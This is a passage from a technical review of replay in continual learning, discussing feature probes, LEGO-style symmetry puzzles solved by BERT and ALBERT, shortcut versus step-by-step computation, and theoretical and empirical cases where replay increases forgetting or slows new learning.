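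*Learn or Recall?* (Zheng, Qiu and Ma, 2023) used the harder test, in which one probe must choose among the classes of all tasks. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models without replay on 15 successive tasks that involved recognising the purpose of a user's request. The models' own accuracy fell from about 98% to 10%, while probe accuracy barely fell after the second task. The researchers traced the models' drop in accuracy to the output weights of old classes, which had moved away from the features they were supposed to match. But on this simple task, even models that started from random weights reached high probe accuracy. A probe trained on plenty of data can succeed with fairly general features, so its success does not prove that the model retained something specific from the old task.

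All of these tests use classification with a modest number of labels. In ordinary pretraining, the same words can have many valid continuations and the loss stays well above zero, so full neural collapse is unlikely. The theory seems most relevant to fine-tuning that repeats a tiny buffer many times, as in the runs where Bethune and colleagues saw models memorise the stored text and forget more. It does not cover another way the output layer can fail, in which the output weights drift for tokens missing from the new text.

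### What a cheap correction could show

If the features are mostly intact, correcting the output layer should take fewer resources than storing more data. Davari and colleagues tried a simple version of this on CIFAR-100. They trained with the contrastive loss and no replay, then used five images per class to estimate each class's mean and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest mean. Average accuracy over the ten tasks was 53.9%. Ordinary replay with a buffer of the same size reached 54.8% but needed about twice the computation. On the first task, accuracy was 48.0% with the class means and 52.1% with replay.

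The five images probably worked this well because the network had not trained on them repeatedly, so their features had neither collapsed nor moved outwards. This suggests replaying only part of a small buffer during training and setting the rest aside to refit the output layer at the end. Lanzillotta and colleagues instead propose preventing the stored images' features from collapsing and moving outwards during training, but they have not yet tested this.

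To test this in a language model, one could train with a 1% buffer, freeze everything except the output layer, and refit that layer on new text mixed with a little old text that had not been replayed. The output layer can have tens of millions of weights, too many for a small text sample to determine, so a correction with fewer parameters, such as one adjustment per token, would be safer. If the loss on other old text fell most of the way back to its original level without hurting performance on the new domain, the remaining forgetting would be mostly in the output layer, and a larger buffer would be an inefficient way to fix it. Otherwise, refitting the whole output layer on abundant old text would show whether the correction was too simple or the features had lost the information.

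## Where replay fails: combining what was learned in separate tasks

Replay trains a model on its old tasks one at a time, so the model may still answer each task correctly but be unable to combine two of them. It may also reach those answers by a different computation from the one it first learned. Redman and colleagues studied these possibilities with symbolic puzzles simple enough to analyse step by step. Replay preserved the answers to the separate puzzles but did not teach the models to combine tasks.

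### The LEGO puzzle

The puzzle comes from *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022), where LEGO stands for Learning Equality and Group Operations. Each puzzle is a chain of short equations, called clauses. The first clause gives a variable its value, and each later clause computes a new variable from the previous one. The clauses appear in shuffled order, and the transformer must work out the value of every variable.

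In the version that Redman and colleagues used, the values are the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which are the movements that leave it looking the same. "Val" leaves the triangle alone, "rotate" turns it by 120 degrees and "spin" by 240 degrees. "Flip", "reflect" and "mirror" are reflections across its three axes. Combining any two symmetries gives another of the six. A shuffled puzzle might be:

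c = b ∘ reflect; a = spin; d = c ∘ reflect; b = a ∘ val

The solution takes four steps:

1. a is spin.
2. b is spin ∘ val, which is still spin.
3. c is spin ∘ reflect, which is mirror.
4. d is mirror ∘ reflect, which is spin again.

### Three flip-flop tasks

Redman and colleagues made three tasks from this puzzle. Each task uses only two of the six values, and each clause either keeps the current value or switches it to the other.

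| Task | Possible values | Keeps the value | Switches the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spin, mirror | val | reflect |
| 2 | rotate, reflect | val | mirror |
| 3 | val, flip | val | flip |

The tasks have the same logic under different names, so a model that learns a general method on the first can reuse it on the others.

The researchers trained BERT and ALBERT transformers from scratch. BERT has separate weights in each layer, while ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. They trained both models on four-clause chains for 100 passes per task and tested them on examples with up to six clauses.

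On chains longer than those in training, ALBERT did much better than chance on the fifth and sixth variables, while BERT scored about 50%, no better than guessing between the two values. ALBERT also showed strong forward transfer, measured as the number of passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on the first task divided by the number needed on the second. BERT showed weaker transfer, and one of its four runs never learned the later tasks.

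Without replay, accuracy on earlier tasks falls to nearly 0%, far below chance. The tasks have no values in common, so a model that answers every puzzle with the newest task's values gets all the old puzzles wrong. It could score zero this way even if it could still follow a chain. This resembles the shift that Palit and colleagues found, in which new answers replaced all the old ones at once. Redman and colleagues did not test whether the old method had survived.

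### Six hundred examples preserve the answers

For the replay experiments, the researchers used smaller versions of both models, with six layers and one attention head per layer. An attention head is one of the parallel units that move information between positions. Each task had 60,000 training examples, and storing 1% of them (600 examples) nearly eliminated forgetting. Mixing these at random into the new data also left forward transfer intact in both models. For ALBERT, replay prevented forgetting even on the fifth variable, one step beyond the training length.

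The share of replayed examples in the training data is less clear. If the researchers simply added the stored examples to the new data, that share was also about 1% during the second task, and the model trained on each stored example 100 times. These tasks also suit replay well, because a puzzle's values and steps show which task it belongs to, so one set of weights can solve all three.

### A loop or a shortcut

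People would probably solve the puzzle with a loop, finding one variable at a time down the chain. A transformer could do the same by handling one clause per layer. ALBERT seems well suited to this because it applies the same operation in every layer, whereas BERT would have to learn it separately for each layer.

A shortcut solution is a computation that gives correct answers on the training distribution but does not generalise beyond it. In a flip-flop task, the last variable depends only on the starting value and on whether the number of switches is odd or even. In the puzzle above, reflect appears twice, so d must equal a, and the model can find d without working out b or c.

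Zhang and colleagues found signs of such a shortcut in the original puzzle, which had 12 clauses and two values, 1 and −1. Models trained from scratch learned the last variable before almost all the others, even though it takes the most steps to compute. The last variable is easy to identify because it appears only once in the puzzle, while every other variable appears twice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models counted minus signs. When they trained models on only the first five variables and the last one, the models were much less accurate on the variables in between, which they attribute to the shortcut.

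Redman and colleagues looked for both methods in attention maps, which show how much each position draws on every other. In the small ALBERT model, tokens in each clause attended mainly to the previous clause, as a loop would require. This pattern was strongest in the later layers and strengthened after the second task. In the later layers of the small BERT model, every position attended mostly to the same token in the first clause, which suggests the model skipped the steps in between.

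The number of layers each model needed supports the same conclusion. ALBERT needed at least four layers to solve four-clause chains, and at least six to do well on the fifth variable. BERT could solve four-clause chains with only two layers if it had enough attention heads, so it cannot have been handling one clause per layer.

But attention maps show where information can flow, not how the model uses it, and Redman and colleagues say that causal tests are still needed. Zhang and colleagues had gone a little further by fitting linear probes at every layer. In ALBERT, the number of variables a probe could read rose roughly in proportion to depth, as one would expect from a loop, but the pattern in BERT was less regular. Probes can show that a value is present at a layer, but not that later layers use it.

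### What a causal test looks like

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) ran such a test on GPT-2 and Pythia models, which read from left to right, as modern chatbots do. They trained the models to track the order of a few objects through a series of rearrangements. With three objects, the six possible rearrangements combine in the same way as the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle.

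Their main method, activation patching, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a sequence and record its internal vectors.
2. Change the first move, so that the right answer changes, and run the model again.
3. During the second run, replace the vectors at some positions in one layer with those from the first run.
4. If the answer changes back to that of the first run, the model was using information in the replaced vectors.

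The models showed no evidence of a step-by-step loop. Some combined neighbouring moves in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so eight moves took three rounds instead of eight. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then found the rest of the answer by a similar pairing process. Models of the first kind generally did better on longer sequences, but both kinds became much less accurate soon after the sequences exceeded the training length.

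ALBERT could still be using a loop. The sequences had 100 moves, far more than the models had layers, so those models could not have handled one move per layer. The small ALBERT model had six layers for four clauses, so it could have handled one clause per layer. But attention to the previous clause is weak evidence for a loop, because pairing also begins by combining each step with its neighbour. Patching the small ALBERT model could show whether it uses a loop or pairing.

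Li and colleagues also found that the order of the training data alone could change which method a model learned. Redman and colleagues trained each model four times, which is a small sample for a general claim about architecture. Their models also started from random weights. On the original puzzle, Zhang and colleagues found that a pretrained BERT generalised to longer chains much better than one without pretraining, so pretrained models may not share BERT's weakness.

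### Does replay preserve the computation?

If replay preserves the computation as well as the answers, attention on old puzzles should change little during training on a new task. Redman and colleagues compared attention maps for first-task puzzles before and after training on the second task, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern. The maps stayed more similar with replay than without it in both BERT and ALBERT, though in BERT the preserved pattern was apparently the shortcut. The test used a 10% buffer, so the effect of a 1% buffer on attention is unknown.

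Research shows that a model combining images and text can keep giving the same answers while the evidence it relies on changes. In *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026) trained such a model on eight successive tasks. They hid one source of evidence at a time, such as part of the image or the text recognised in it, and measured how much the loss rose. A large rise means the model relied on that source.

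Adding a penalty on changes in the model's outputs reduced the average drop in accuracy from 2.72 to 1.57 points. But in 66.3% of the comparisons, up from 14.4% without the penalty, accuracy stayed nearly the same while the model's reliance on different evidence shifted considerably. Part of this increase arose because only comparisons with a small drop in accuracy could count, and the penalty made those more common. The experiment used no old examples, so it does not show what replay would do, but ordinary replay has the same weakness because its loss depends only on the outputs.

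Researchers can also directly penalise changes in the model's computation. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on logic, maths, code, safety and instruction following, in that order. During replay, the model answered old prompts and learned from the probabilities that its previous version assigned to those answers. In some runs, extra penalties kept the attention patterns and internal vectors close to those of the previous version.

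These penalties helped only when replay was scarce. When all the old domains shared seven replay steps per stage, the penalties raised the average score on 14 benchmarks from 46.66 to 47.62. When each old domain had three or seven replay steps of its own, the average changed by 0.25 and −0.05 points respectively, which is within evaluation noise. Either the ordinary replay loss already preserved the useful parts of the computation, or the model found other computations that worked equally well, and benchmark scores cannot show which explanation is correct.

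### Why the buffer lacks the combinations

To test whether models could combine tasks, Redman and colleagues designed another set of flip-flop tasks that all had one value in common. A chain could then start in one task and pass through the shared value into another. They trained the small models on the separate tasks and tested them on the "full" task, which includes these mixed chains. ALBERT's accuracy on the fifth variable was as follows:

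| Training | Accuracy on the full task |
|---|---|
| Separate tasks in sequence, no replay | about 35% |
| Separate tasks in sequence, with replay | nearly 60% |
| Full task from the start | 85% |

The first score is only slightly better than chance. Replay helped considerably but still left the model about 25 points below full training. The results for BERT were similar.

An invented example shows what is missing. Suppose the first task switches between val and flip, the second between val and reflect, and the third between val and mirror. Now consider this chain:

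a = flip; b = a ∘ flip; c = b ∘ reflect; d = c ∘ val

The answers are flip, val, reflect and reflect. The model trained on flip ∘ flip in the first task and val ∘ reflect in the second, but no training example contained both. A larger buffer doesn't help, because even the complete data from all three tasks contains no mixed chains.

The gap grows with the length of the chain. If the full task contains every chain that can be built from these steps, the numbers of distinct chains, ignoring variable names and clause order, are:

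| Clauses | All chains | Chains within one task | Mixed chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76 | 46 | 30 (39%) |
| 5 | 208 | 94 | 114 (55%) |
| 6 | 568 | 190 | 378 (67%) |

Given these counts, both measured scores are close to what we would expect if replay restored each task separately but taught the model nothing about combining them. Assume that every chain is equally common and that a model guesses among the four values when it can't solve a chain. A model without replay that solves only the 32 five-clause chains of the last task would then have an expected accuracy of 32/208 + (176/208)/4, or about 37%. A model with replay that solves all 94 single-task chains would score about 59%. This is only a rough check, because the researchers did not report separate scores for single-task and mixed chains, and real models don't guess evenly.

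The model can solve every new and replayed example by recognising the task and counting switches, so it can minimise the training loss without learning more. This shortcut fails when different reflections are mixed, because their order can matter. For instance, flip ∘ reflect is rotate, but reflect ∘ flip is spin. No example in the buffer exposes this error, so replay may even reinforce the shortcut.

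The comparison with full training therefore doesn't show that learning the tasks in sequence caused the failure. A better control would be a model trained jointly on the three separate tasks. If that model also scored about 60%, the missing combinations would explain the whole failure.

### Training on stitched sequences

Redman and colleagues next added the missing combinations to the training data. The models trained on the first task alone, then on chains that combined old and new tasks, and finally on the full task. The small ALBERT model became about as accurate as one trained on the full task from the start. The small BERT model did not, even though its last stage used the same kind of data. The researchers conclude that the shortcut BERT learned in the first stage had become entrenched.

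This goes beyond ordinary replay, because the researchers constructed new puzzles and supplied the right answers. They describe the result as an upper limit on what generative replay, in which a model of the old data produces the examples, might achieve. Self-generated replay would probably fall short of that limit. A model trained only on separate tasks will mostly generate chains from separate tasks, and if prompted with a mixed chain, it may well answer incorrectly. A short program could supply the right answers for the triangle puzzle, but people or a stronger model might have to write or check the examples for open-ended skills, such as explaining a legal argument in a newly learned language.

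### Does replay damage code generation?

A more serious criticism is that replay can damage an old skill even when the test doesn't require combining tasks. Meng (2026), in *Beyond Retention*, argues that this happens with code because a small error can make a whole program fail. Meng trained Qwen-1.5B on four tasks in order: classifying opinions, summarising meetings, completing Python code and answering science questions. After the last task, accuracy on code was 10.50% without replay and 8.37% with it. Replay helped the other two old tasks, raising accuracy on opinions from 63% to 76%.

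The evidence for harm is weak. The code test had 400 items, so the difference is eight or nine answers, about one standard error if the two sets of answers are independent. Meng reports no repeated runs. The paper still has placeholders such as "[e.g., 2e-4]" in place of the learning rate and other settings, and it doesn't give the buffer size. The code score of 8.37% is also puzzling, because accuracy on 400 items should be a multiple of 0.25%.

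Another of Meng's results suggests how large the noise may be. One comparison run briefly trained the model on old examples to collect gradients but did not use them to restrict later training. The published algorithm does this brief training on a temporary copy, so the run should be equivalent to ordinary training without replay. Yet it scored 8.42% on code and 51% on opinions, compared with 10.50% and 63% for the ordinary run. Either the experiment did not follow the published algorithm, or two equivalent runs can differ by about as much as the supposed harm from replay.

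Larger studies used the same source of Python code and found no such harm. *TRACE* (2023) is a benchmark of eight successive tasks in which science questions also come directly after code. With replay, the code scores of five language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters rose by 1.5 to 4.4 points after training on the science questions. *HFT* (2024) reports that without replay, LLaMA-2-chat-7B's code score on the same benchmark fell from 57.0 to 49.2 after the science questions, then recovered to 54.0 by the end of the sequence. The two sets of runs may differ in other settings, but they suggest that replay protected code performance at the point where Meng reports damage.

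*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* makes a direct comparison on the same eight tasks, with 1% of the data stored for replay and results averaged over three runs. Qiu's experiments add different code tests and a different form of replay. The table gives the final code scores.

| Model | Replay | Score without replay | Score with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Buffer size not given | 10.50 | 8.37 |
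| Llama 3.1 8B | Stored fraction 1% | 64.27 | 64.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stored fraction 1% | 63.49 | 65.18 |
| Qiu's 1.5-billion-parameter model | 28 replay steps in total | 61.16 | 63.71 |
| Qiu's 1.5-billion-parameter model | 70 replay steps in total | 61.16 | 67.52 |

The studies measure code differently, so scores are comparable only within a row. The Llama result is more reliable than the Qwen3 one. In the same paper, most task scores for a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, are 0.40 points below those for Qwen3, and the Qwen2.5-7B scores do not average to the reported totals. These problems cast doubt on both sets of Qwen scores. Qiu's replay runs also had more training steps than the run without replay, and the table shows one training run for each setting.

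In Llama, the 1% buffer left the code score unchanged but raised the score for classifying statements about interest rates from 43.69 to 69.00. Llama may have forgotten little about code, leaving replay little to repair. So Meng could be right that replay helps some skills more than others, but the stronger studies give no reason to think that replay generally harms coding performance.

### Writing out the steps

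These benchmarks test each skill separately, so they do not show whether replay preserves a language model's ability to combine skills. The small puzzle solvers had to produce every answer in a single pass through their layers, but a language model can write down each intermediate result and use it in the next step. A mixed chain then becomes a series of steps, each from a task the model has already learned.

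Small experiments support part of this idea. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), transformers that had learned shortcuts became much less accurate when the mix of inputs changed. A model with a built-in preference for recent tokens, trained to write out every intermediate state, learned a step-by-step solution that still worked after the change.

Long chains remain difficult for many current models. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one. Neither study trained its models on separate tasks in sequence, so it is unknown whether written reasoning can make up for the combinations missing from a replay buffer.

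## When replay increases forgetting or slows new learning

Meng's code scores are too noisy to show that replay damages an old skill, but replay can provably do so in simple models. In *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*, Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) construct linear tasks for which replaying a few old examples causes more forgetting than replaying none. One set of weights solves all the tasks exactly and the data contains no noise, so conflicting tasks and wrong labels can't explain the extra forgetting.

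### Repairing one example and damaging another

Their construction uses three examples. The old task contains x1 = (1, 0, 0) and x2 = (0.354, 0.354, 0.866), and the new task contains x3 = (0, 0, 1). A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. If the correct weights are (0, 0.926, −0.378), the right answer is 0 for both old examples and −0.378 for the new one.

Training starts with all weights at zero, which already fits the old task. Gradient descent then moves to the nearest weights that fit everything in the current training data:

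| Replayed with x3 | Final weights | Output for x1 | Output for x2 | Squared error on the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, −0.378) | 0 | −0.327 | 0.107 |
| x1 | (0, 0, −0.378) | 0 | −0.327 | 0.107 |
| x2 | (0.463, 0.463, −0.378) | 0.463 | 0 | 0.214 |
| x1 and x2 | (0, 0.926, −0.378) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without replay, only the third weight changes, which makes the answer for x2 wrong but doesn't affect x1. Replaying only x2 corrects its answer by raising the first two weights equally, because x2 contains those two features in equal amounts. But the answer for x1 depends entirely on the first weight, which should have stayed at zero, so the total error doubles. Replaying both examples keeps the first weight at zero and removes all the forgetting.

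Mahdaviyeh and colleagues turn this into a worst-case theorem by putting x1 in every task except the last and x2 in only one. Without replay, the average forgetting shrinks as the number of tasks grows, to about 0.001 after 101 tasks with the weights above. If the model replays x2 during the last task, forgetting stays at 0.214 however many tasks there are. (The paper prints a smaller constant, but its own vectors give this one, and the theorem holds either way.)

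### When random examples do harm

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also prove that, when the inputs have enough dimensions, replaying randomly chosen old examples increases forgetting on average for some pairs of tasks, so the harm does not require an unlucky choice of example. This can happen even when the number of replayed examples is a fixed fraction of the number of dimensions.

Forgetting depends on the angle θ between the directions in weight space that the old and new tasks leave undetermined. Suppose each task leaves one such direction. After training on the old task, the model's remaining error lies along the old task's direction. Training on the new task keeps a fraction cos θ of that error, and a fraction sin θ of what remains affects the old task. The squared forgetting is therefore proportional to cos²θ sin²θ, which is about 0.015 at 7 degrees, 0.25 at 45 degrees and 0.03 at 80 degrees.

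Replayed examples restrict the weights further and so tend to widen the angle. If the angle starts near zero, a little replay moves it towards 45 degrees, which increases forgetting. For a three-dimensional case where the angle starts at about 7 degrees, the researchers prove that replaying one random example multiplies the expected forgetting by at least 1.4. The exact factor is about 4, though forgetting starts from a very low level.

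They also give two conditions under which replay is safe. If the model forgets nothing without replay, the replayed examples have zero loss and don't change the weights. With two tasks, replay also does no harm on average if the smallest angle between their undetermined directions is at least 45 degrees.

### Checks on small networks

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained a network with one hidden layer on these linear tasks, in 3 and in 50 dimensions. In their tests on handwritten digits, replay always helped when the first task was telling 0 from 1 and the second was telling 6 from 7. When the first task was telling 0 from 6 and the second was telling 1 from 7, replaying two images increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. They suggest that the boundary between 0 and 6 is sensitive to which images the network replays because the two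 digits look alike.

In another test, the second task used the same digits rotated by 45 degrees, and the network replayed a single image. Replaying a 4 reduced forgetting by about 3%, while replaying a 5 made no clear difference on average and increased forgetting in many individual runs.

These buffers hold much less than 1% of the old data. Two digits have about 12,000 training images in the standard dataset, so four images would be about 0.03% of them. Dipu and colleagues tested larger buffers and found that forgetting fell as the buffer grew in all 20 of their task pairs. Their smallest buffer held 25 images, so they could have missed harm from buffers of two or three images.

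### Forgetting with all the old data

In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) prove that a network can forget a task even when it trains on all past data at every stage. In their model, each input has a feature that indicates its class and another part that contains only random noise. The network can reduce its training loss by learning the feature or by memorising the noise in individual examples, but memorising noise doesn't help it classify new examples.

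After m tasks, the outcome for task k depends on a cumulative signal-to-noise ratio:

S = Σ α_p³ A(p,k) / (σ√d)³, summed over tasks p = 1 to m

Here α_p is the strength of the useful feature in task p, and A(p,k) is the overlap between the features of tasks p and k, from 0 for unrelated features to 1 for identical ones. The noise has standard deviation σ in d dimensions. If later tasks add noise to memorise but little signal related to task k, the network can classify task k correctly at first but later fall to about chance accuracy on it. The paper's conditions for forgetting and for retention overlap, so the theorem is more reliable about which quantities matter than about exactly where forgetting begins.

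Because the strengths are cubed, a strong task can contribute more to learning a weak task than the weak task's own data does. If the strong task's feature is three times as strong and the overlap is 0.7, it contributes 0.7 × 27, or about 19 times as much. At an overlap of 0.1, it contributes 2.7 times as much. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend training on tasks with strong signals first. In simulations with three tasks, this order helped the weaker tasks when the overlap was 0.3 or 0.7 but made little difference at 0.1.

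In another simulation, all the tasks had equally weak signals and an overlap of 0.01. The network learned the first task and then forgot it despite full replay. By contrast, completely unrelated tasks are safe in Mahdaviyeh and colleagues' setting because the data has no noise to memorise.

### Overfitting to the buffer

In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) found that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's earlier concern about overfitting by memorising stored examples was partly right. Verwimp and colleagues trained networks on sequences of five image tasks and measured the loss along the straight line between the weights after the first task and the weights after later ones.

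Replay kept the weights in the region where the first task's loss was low, but training ended at the edge of that region. Training on the new task moves the weights outwards until the loss on the stored images begins to rise. When the buffer is small, the loss on the stored images is a poor guide to where the edge is, and it can be zero at weights where the loss on test images is already high.

As a remedy, they took a few extra training steps on the buffer alone after each task, to move the weights back from the edge. With 100 stored digit images in total, this raised average accuracy from 72.9% to 82.3%. With 1,000 images, accuracy rose only from 90.2% to 91.8%. Overfitting reduced the benefit of replay in these experiments but did not eliminate it. Even without the extra steps, replay raised average accuracy by 7 to 60 points, depending on the dataset.

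### Mixing old data in or reviewing it afterwards

Those extra steps are a brief review of old data after the new task. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* favours this approach in theory when tasks are very different or the data is noisy. The researchers also tested a hybrid on ResNet-18. The hybrid mixed in most old tasks as usual but saved the one least similar to the new task for a review at the end. The table gives their results on five tasks from Tiny-ImageNet, with and without deliberate corruption of one task's images. The last column, mean accuracy just after learning, equals the final accuracy plus four fifths of the forgetting.

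| Images | Replay | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mixed | 61.1% | 13.3 points | 71.7% |
| Original | Hybrid | 63.3% | 9.6 points | 71.0% |
| One task corrupted | Mixed | 52.7% | 15.2 points | 64.9% |
| One task corrupted | Hybrid | 55.1% | 1.9 points | 56.6% |

The hybrid had higher final accuracy in both cases. With the corrupted task, though, most of the sharp drop in forgetting occurred because ending each stage on old data left the network less accurate on the task it had just learned, so its accuracy had less room to fall later. Final accuracy is the fairer measure here, and it rose by only about two points.

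### Larger buffers and model capacity

A larger buffer can also make a new task harder to learn. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, analyse this in linear models with p parameters, n new examples and s stored ones. When the model has more parameters than examples, noise adds an error on the newest task that is roughly proportional to

p / (p − n − s − 1)

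With 3,000 parameters and 1,000 new examples, this factor is 1.5 without a buffer, 3 with 1,000 stored examples and 30 with 1,900. As the number of examples approaches the number of parameters, the model can barely fit every example, and fitting the noise severely distorts its weights. If the tasks are similar, stored examples also help the model learn the new one, so the total error first falls and then rises as the buffer grows. In the researchers' example, the error starts to rise near 1,000 stored examples, and with a larger model it starts to rise at a larger buffer size.

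For models with fewer parameters than examples, they conclude that more replay always helps the newest task and does not affect retention. This cannot be true in general, because in the one-weight model, where the tasks conflict, replay helps the old task and hurts the new one. Their formulas for the underparameterized case seem to apply only when the tasks share a solution.

In their experiments on deep networks, replay impaired new learning more consistently. On the last of 20 Tiny-ImageNet tasks, the error was 1.01 without a buffer, 1.05 with a stored fraction of 5%, 1.12 with 10% and 1.27 with 50%. On CIFAR-100, they increased the buffer from 2,000 to 10,000 images, or from 4% to 20% of the whole training set. Accuracy on the newest task fell for five of the seven methods and rose for the other two.

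Part of this decline probably occurs because the score without replay was inflated, not because the network learns less well. In class-incremental learning, a network without replay tends to assign every image to one of the newest classes, which raises its score on the newest task. Replay removes this inflation. The size of the decline also depends on which images are stored. On CIFAR-10, a 50% buffer raised the new-task error from 0.196 to 0.382 with randomly chosen images, but only from 0.195 to 0.218 with images chosen to match each class's average features.

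### When storage is cheap and computation is not

*Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of lost plasticity. With all the old CIFAR-100 data in the buffer, a network that continued from its previous weights had a higher training loss than one that restarted from fresh weights before each task. Both trained on the same data, so a bias towards the newest classes cannot explain the difference.

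They argue that computation is now a tighter limit than storage. By their figures, eight A100 processors cost over $30 an hour to rent, while a terabyte of storage costs less than $25 a month. Replay is expensive mainly because training on more old data takes longer. The table compares continuing from the previous weights with training from scratch on the same CIFAR-100 data.

| Stored fraction | Continued training with replay | Training from scratch on buffer and new data |
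|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| 20% | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 60% | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 75.7% | 78.9% |

Larger buffers raised overall accuracy at every size tested, so the better retention outweighed any loss in new learning. But with buffers of 60% or more, the old weights were a worse starting point than random ones. Moving the less active weights partway back to their values from before the task, then averaging the weights over the rest of training, remedied this with less compute than full retraining. With an 80% buffer, this method reached 77.7% accuracy and used about as much compute as ordinary replay.

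In this setup, a larger buffer also means more replay, because each batch is drawn from the new data and the buffer combined. By the tenth task, a 4% buffer holds 1,800 images alongside 5,000 new ones, so 26% of the training images are replayed. An 80% buffer holds 36,000, which raises the share to 88%. Drawing only a small part of each batch from a large buffer would separate buffer size from the amount of replay. The buffer would then add variety without supplying most of the training data.

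Plasticity loss also has causes other than replay. When Liu and colleagues stopped replaying earlier tasks, their language model's ability to learn new facts declined even faster. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, gradually got worse at learning Vietnamese after long training on other languages. This happened whether the languages came one after another or in a constant mixture. Larger models took longer to show the decline, but the delay grew more slowly than model size.

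### When old data improves the new task

Replay can also improve new learning. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained language models with 150 million parameters on general web text, then on 4 million tokens from a new domain. Mixing more web text into the second stage lowered the loss on the new domain. This "replay" used fresh text from the old source rather than stored examples.

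They express the gain as data efficiency, which is how many times more new data the same training would need without replay to reach the same loss. The last column gives results for a single learning-rate schedule across both stages, compared with its own baseline.

| New domain | Ordinary fine-tuning | Single learning-rate schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| Maths | 1.49 | 1.85 |
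| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 |

Training on 4 million tokens of instructions with replay worked about as well as training on 7.5 million without it. Kotha and Liang suggest this is because replay slightly reduces an instability in the first steps of fine-tuning and may keep the model from overfitting a small dataset.

These gains don't contradict the losses in the image experiments, because the conditions differ. Kotha and Liang's new data was scarce enough that repeating it too often raised the loss, so overfitting was the main limit on learning. Their old data was abundant and varied. They also kept the number of steps on new data fixed and shortened pretraining to make room for replay, so replay did not reduce training on the new task. In the image experiments, old and new classes compete for the same outputs, and old data can fill most of each batch.

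The replay share also matters. Kotha and Liang report the best share for each domain, and code tolerated less replay than instructions or maths. Replay stopped helping when the first stage of training had already included three quarters of the new data. In the legal-text runs in *Replay on Demand*, a 10% share slightly lowered the loss on new text, while a 50% share raised it.

In tests on models with 8 billion parameters, replay improved accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and up to 2% on questions in Basque. These runs added old data to the new data, so they needed more computation. A 50% replay share doubles the number of steps.

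### How likely harm is in large transformers

Replaying a varied sample of real training data is unlikely to make a large transformer forget more overall than using no replay. The average-case proof concerns pairs of tasks with little forgetting even without replay, while replay is most useful when forgetting is severe. The digit buffers that increased forgetting held only a few images, and the full-replay simulations used 10 or 100 examples per task in 1,000 dimensions, which makes memorising noise easy. Large models also often have spare capacity, which makes forgetting less likely.

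The more realistic risks come from poor replay data, such as the substitute text in the Verilog test by Marek and colleagues, or a buffer so small that the model memorises it through repetition. Replay slows learning of the new task more often than it increases forgetting. This slowdown occurs mainly when old data takes up a large part of a fixed training budget.

Harm to particular skills is harder to rule out. Replaying x2 restored performance on x2 but worsened it on the example outside the buffer, and a buffer that covers only some of a model's skills could likewise harm the others. An average over all old data could hide this harm, and so could a test on the same kinds of examples that the model replays. Researchers could look for it by leaving some old skills out of the buffer, then comparing performance on those skills after training with and without replay.
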